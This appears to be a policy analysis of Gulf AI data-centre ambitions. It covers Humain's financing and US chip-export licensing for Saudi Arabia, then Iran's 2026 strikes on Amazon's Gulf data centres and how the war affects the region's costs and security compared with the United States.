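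In the autumn of 2026, Humain was seeking $2.5 billion from local and foreign investors for a data centre fund, on top of Aramco's $2.6 billion. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported loans from the state's National Infrastructure Fund, the first under a January framework for up to $1.2 billion.

The three sources total about $5.8 billion. At Epoch AI's projected cost for Abu Dhabi, that would pay for about 150 megawatts, while 3 gigawatts would cost $114 billion. Humain won't have to pay for everything itself, because partners such as Amazon and xAI may buy their own chips, and Humain can use customers' contracts as security for loans. But even if partners paid for three-quarters, Humain would need nearly five times what it has raised or is seeking from these sources.

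Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that about $293 million of the state loans is for chips that would use 25 megawatts, and $373 million is for substations and power lines that could supply 1,000 megawatts. Nexithon takes this as a sign that Saudi Arabia has a greater shortage of power connections than of chips. The split may also reflect ordinary planning, since a grid connection takes years to build and lasts for decades, while chips lose value from the day they arrive.

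### Why Saudi buyers still need licences

Saudi Arabia is still under the licence requirement that BIS extended to the Gulf in 2023. Unlike the UAE, it is not in group A:5, so even a Saudi ministry needs a licence for advanced AI chips. The approvals for Amazon, xAI and the other American companies on BIS's list apply only to chips in the UAE, so these companies also need licences for chips in Saudi Arabia, unless Congress passes the exemption for trusted American companies in the AI Overwatch Act.

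A lack of military ties is probably not the reason. The Daily Tribune's *Saudi AI firm Humain inks Nvidia deal as US allows chip sales* reported that the United States named Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally in November 2025 and agreed to sell it F-35 fighters. When BIS promoted the UAE, it cited the country's part in the strikes on Iran and its export control system. G42 had also worked under American conditions since 2024, before Humain existed.

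There is no public sign that Saudi Arabia has formally asked for the same status. Soliman told Hancock that Humain was bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for "a G42-style arrangement with Washington". Its largest new investor since then is Aramco, which leaves Humain wholly owned by a Saudi state fund and a state-controlled oil company. If the US demands American ownership, as it has with G42, Humain is now further from meeting that demand.

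### The known conditions and the Chinese connections

The US has published very little about what Humain had to promise. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported that BIS would monitor whether G42 and Humain met their security and reporting requirements. *Buying a brain*, an article in the Saudi-owned magazine Al Majalla, gives more detail about the talks. It says the US prohibited Chinese equipment in the data centres, and that negotiators discussed who could access the chips, which uses were allowed and how American officials would monitor them. The Saudi side accepted safeguards but rejected anything it thought would compromise its control over its own technology.

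This leaves open what happens if an American inspector wants to see something Riyadh considers a sovereign matter, such as the defence ministry's use of the chips. The Middle East Institute in Washington supports the sales but wants the Commerce Department to publish the requirements. Other Gulf companies would then also know what they must do to qualify.

Humain, unlike G42, had no Chinese investments to sell when it started, but other parts of the Saudi state and economy have ties to China. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* cites Huawei's cloud region in Saudi Arabia. Aramco has large energy investments in China, and the Financial Times reported in May 2024 that Aramco's venture fund Prosperity7, the former Rain AI investor, had put money into Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer. The US blacklisted Zhipu in January 2025.

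Checking Humain alone would be incomplete, as it would be at G42. This matters more now that Aramco is both an owner of Humain and one of its customers. None of this shows that Humain has given a Chinese company access to its chips.

### Whether large Saudi purchases serve the United States

Soliman makes the main case for the sales, arguing that the US should build compute in friendly countries to stay ahead of China. Clear American standards would also give other countries a reason to choose American over Chinese technology. Saudi Arabia fits this argument well in some respects, because American companies are due to use much of the capacity and the chips need American software and servicing for as long as they run.

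Saudi Arabia's pledge to invest nearly $1 trillion adds less to the case than its size suggests, because it covers the whole economy, has no deadline and doesn't commit the country to build any particular data centre in the United States. Humain's planned American sites would be a more definite benefit, but they draw on the same supply of Nvidia chips as other companies' sites.

The opposing argument is that the plans have grown faster than demand or oversight. Humain announced 600,000 chips before it had permission for any of its Nvidia orders, and much of its early demand comes from companies it has invested in. If it builds more than it can rent out, it will have idle machines and loans to repay, which would give it a reason to accept customers without vetting them carefully. BIS's November 2026 rule forbids unlicensed supply to large Chinese users, but a customer can hide its ownership.

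Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026), expects Nvidia to honour its contracts in the Gulf but to focus more on compliance and on checking how customers use the chips. He also expects "fewer splashy announcements".

The objection about need is strong against the 600,000 chips but fairly weak against the 35,000. *US authorises export of advanced semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reports that the first batch is worth roughly $1 billion. That batch would fit into one medium-sized data centre, and there are enough interested customers to fill it. Saudi Arabia still needs licences, so BIS can hold back each later batch until Humain has a finished building, a power connection and customers that BIS has checked. BIS gave up that option for G42 in July.

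## Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres

Iran began hitting Amazon's data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel started bombing Iran. By September Amazon had told customers that it could not recover some of their data in the UAE, or anything they had stored only in Bahrain. American companies had chosen the Gulf partly because they could build there quickly. The war has made construction slower and more expensive.

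### From the first fire to the permanent losses

Amazon at first said only that "objects" had struck one of its UAE data centres on the afternoon of 1 March and started a fire. Around 60 services were down, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. A day later the company confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that another had landed near a third site, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and the water used to put out fires caused further damage (Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026)). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) lists banking and payments among the services that failed.

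Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into "availability zones", which have separate buildings and power supplies so that one can fail without stopping the others. The March strikes affected two of the three zones in the UAE. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline.

A ceasefire followed, but President Trump declared it over in July. On 21 July the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that runs Iran's missile programme, said it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026) could not verify the claim when they reported it in *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*. Satellite images later showed damage at two sites. According to *卫星图像显示亚马逊巴林数据中心遭伊朗导弹重创* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial website 中财网, the conflict monitor ACLED recorded four strikes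 between 18 and 24 July, two of them on a Bahraini telecoms company's data centre that hosted Amazon's services.

On 15 September Amazon wrote off one of the three UAE zones and the entire Bahrain region. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that most customers had already moved, many using backups. Amazon was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, when the region will have been offline for about nine months.

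### Iran's reasons and the threat to Stargate UAE

Iran says it targeted Amazon because the US military uses AI on the company's platform, according to The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* (2026). CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* states that the infrastructure that hosted Gulf banks was also processing targeting data for American operations. Outsiders can't easily check this, because cloud companies rarely disclose which buildings handle military work. If it is true, Iran had a military reason for the strikes, although the strikes also cut civilians off from their banks.

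Iran threatened companies other than Amazon, publishing a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel that included sites belonging to Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Oracle. Debris from an interception slightly damaged an Oracle building in Dubai. The Revolutionary Guards also posted videos threatening Stargate UAE, OpenAI's planned cluster in Abu Dhabi (Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything data center builders and hyperscalers could wish*). Iran does not appear to have struck the site, and Khazna has since finished the first buildings there.

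### Why a data centre is hard to defend

A large data centre can't be moved, anyone can find it on satellite images, and fences and guards don't protect it from drones. Atalan points out in *The Gulf’s AI Strategy Needs Resiliency* that Amazon designed its physical security mainly to keep out intruders.

An attacker can also disable a data centre without hitting its chips. The site needs large transformers to bring in power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the average wait for a new one in North America at more than two years, so a site without spares could stand idle for a long time after one accurate hit. The chips must also shut down within minutes if cooling fails, because a rack of 72 GB300 chips gives off about as much heat as 70 household fan heaters. The undersea cables to Africa and Asia run through the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz.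 If Iran or its allies cut them, data centres in Abu Dhabi would lose many of their foreign customers even if their chips were undamaged.

Air defences stop most Iranian missiles and drones, but not enough to protect a data centre from a concentrated attack. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, reports that 150 of Iran's 2,201 ballistic missiles and 253 of its 5,208 drones had got through by 6 May. He concludes that defending AI data centres is "eminently feasible". But at those rates, about 7 per cent for missiles and 5 per cent for drones, an attacker who sends 10 missiles or 14 drones at one site has about an even chance of getting at least one through. These rates are averages over the whole war, and a drone that gets past the defences can still miss. A site with its own guns and jammers should do better than average, but batteries used to guard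 data centres are then unavailable to cities and airports.

Builders can also harden the site. Integrated Security Systems, a company that sells blast-proof panels, estimates that walls and server protection add 5 to 7 per cent to the cost. The UAE has considered putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. That would protect the servers, but the cooling system would still have to release heat at the surface, and the data centre would still need a power supply.

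Redundancy means keeping spare capacity and copies of data elsewhere. Amazon keeps the zones of a region within about 100 kilometres of each other so that it can copy data between them quickly. That distance is enough to protect against a fire or a flood, but InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what the design could withstand. Atalan suggests that Gulf states back up one another's data, or keep backups in places such as India and Singapore. The second option looks safer because Iran can reach all the Gulf states, but it conflicts with one of the Gulf's selling points, that governments and banks can keep their data at home.

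An AI company can copy its data to another country more easily than it can find spare chips there. OpenAI could load a model's weights onto chips abroad within hours, but few companies leave 100 megawatts of chips idle.

Spreading a data centre over several sites limits how much one attack can destroy. Reuters' sources suggested the UAE might do this with its 5-gigawatt campus. If it used five equal sites, Iran would have to hit all five to stop the whole campus, but the UAE would have to defend all five and connect each to the grid. Separate sites work well for answering users' questions but less well for training one very large model, because the chips training it must constantly exchange results.

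### How the war removes the UAE's cost advantage

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy modelled the value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre over 12 years of operation in each of ten countries. Just Security used their results in July to argue that the war had made the UAE a worse place to build data centres than the United States.

Before the war, a developer in the UAE needed about 22 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States. The UAE site was worth 3.5 per cent more than the American one, or about $350 million on a value of roughly $10 billion. At the model's price for delays, the two months saved account for only about a third of that difference. The rest presumably comes from other factors, such as tax.

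The model then adds the effects of a short war and a prolonged one. It doesn't publish a separate cost for each assumption in the UAE, but other figures allow a rough estimate:

| Assumption | Short war | Rough cost | Prolonged war | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 6 months | $350 million | 1 year | $540 million |
| Higher construction cost, excluding computers | 10% | $110 million | 20% | $210 million |
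| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital spending | 0.5% | $130 million | 1% | $260 million |
| Model's result for the UAE | 1.7% behind the US | | 7.8% behind the US | |

The delay costs are the model's figures for an American site. The construction costs use the average of $10.7 million per megawatt in PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026). The insurance costs assume capital spending of $3.8 billion, Epoch AI's projected rate for Abu Dhabi, with later payments discounted by 10 per cent a year. The short-war costs add up to $590 million, fairly close to the $520 million the model subtracts from the UAE's position.

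Of the three assumptions, delay matters most. A six-month delay would by itself wipe out the UAE's whole advantage, because a full 100-megawatt site can earn nearly $200 million a month. Construction costs matter less because computers make up 70 to 80 per cent of the capital cost, and their prices are about the same everywhere.

The insurance assumption is the weakest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a wartime price of $5 million for $100 million of cover, ten times the rate in their short-war case. If that is a yearly price, full cover would cost $190 million a year, and two years of cover would cost more than the six-month delay. A sovereign wealth fund could go without insurance and bear the risk itself.

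The six-month delay may be too pessimistic for the Abu Dhabi campus, whose first buildings were finished about three months late. With a delay of that length, the model's two sites would be almost exactly level. But workers had poured much of the concrete there before the war, while later projects have to order materials through disrupted ports and persuade foreign engineers to come. Fighting also resumed a month after the model was published, so the prolonged case may now fit these later projects better.

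None of these gaps is large compared with the uncertainty. In the model, 5 per cent more revenue raises a site's value by 8.5 per cent, which is more than the UAE falls behind the United States in either war scenario. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compared the same two countries and found similar total costs, with cheaper energy in the United States. The energy finding contradicts Soliman, who says the Gulf has the cheapest energy in the world. GovAI left out differences in how long it takes to connect a large site to the grid, where the UAE has an advantage.

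The comparison also assumes that a company can get power in a place like Texas. Waiting an extra year for it would cost about 5.5 per cent of the site's value, so Abu Dhabi would still be the better choice in a short war. A company short of power at home can have good reason to stay in the Gulf.

### Whether AI investment buys American protection

Some observers thought that Gulf states, in committing to American AI technology in 2025, were also trying to secure American military support for the years after oil. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* suggests that computing power could raise the Gulf's importance in US foreign policy, as oil did.

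The presence of American equipment did not deter Iran, which said it attacked because of Amazon's work for the US military. The investments also gave Gulf governments little say over the war. According to CSIS, Washington did not meaningfully consult them before the first strikes. Just Security concludes that the deals did not commit the United States to defending the Gulf, and that Abu Dhabi and Riyadh are dealing with the consequences of an American war.

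CSIS asks whether alignment with the United States made the Gulf a target. It argues that Iran hit the UAE, which had worked most closely with the US and Israel, harder than Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kuwait. This suggests that alignment may have mattered, but AI is only a small part of that alignment. Iran also attacked Gulf states because they host American bases, and it would probably have done so even if they had never bought Nvidia chips. It hit Qatar's gas plants despite Qatar's more independent foreign policy.

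The idea that the US would fight to protect its companies' chips hasn't really been tested. The first chips under the 2025 agreement reached the UAE only in May, and OpenAI's cluster was still under construction. The Gulf's air defences rely heavily on American interceptors, but Gulf states were buying those long before they planned AI campuses. The UAE got easier access to chips in July, partly as a reward for its help in the war, but this did not include a promise to defend data centres.

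Emirati officials have not publicly changed course. Yousef Al Otaiba, the ambassador in Washington, said in May that "we are not hedging, we are not diversifying". MGX has nevertheless put more money into a data centre near Paris for the French developer Mistral, which gives Abu Dhabi computing capacity out of Iran's range and a partner outside the United States.

### Who kept building

Khazna said in September that it had seen no slowdown in "customer demand or confidence", and Humain said its plans were on schedule. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that the Abu Dhabi developers added protection for workers at the peak of the fighting and continued work. Both companies need investors and tenants, so they have reason to sound confident, and the finished buildings in Abu Dhabi are better evidence than their statements.

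Foreign companies have been more divided. Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, confirmed a $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, while Pure Data Center Group paused its investment decisions in the region, according to The Next Web. Some Gulf customers looked abroad, and Atalan reports that Indian data centres received enquiries for up to 500 megawatts within a couple of weeks, though many of these will not become contracts.

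OpenAI says it is making good progress in the UAE. Its decision to stay in Abu Dhabi is some sign of commitment, since it has pulled back from other foreign Stargate sites, but it has said little about its plans there since the war began. Winston Ma of New York University warned that the Gulf's projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers" without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies.

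Soliman says American companies stay because Gulf states often provide the capital, which leaves the companies with less to lose. This is true for buildings and power supplies, but an American company that owns the chips still bears most of the loss when a missile hits.

Amazon has lost more than any other American cloud company in the Gulf but is still expanding in Saudi Arabia. In September it promised up to 50 megawatts in Riyadh by 2028. That is enough for roughly 17,500 to 25,000 GB300s, at most a sixth of the 150,000 chips that it and Humain announced for the city before the war.
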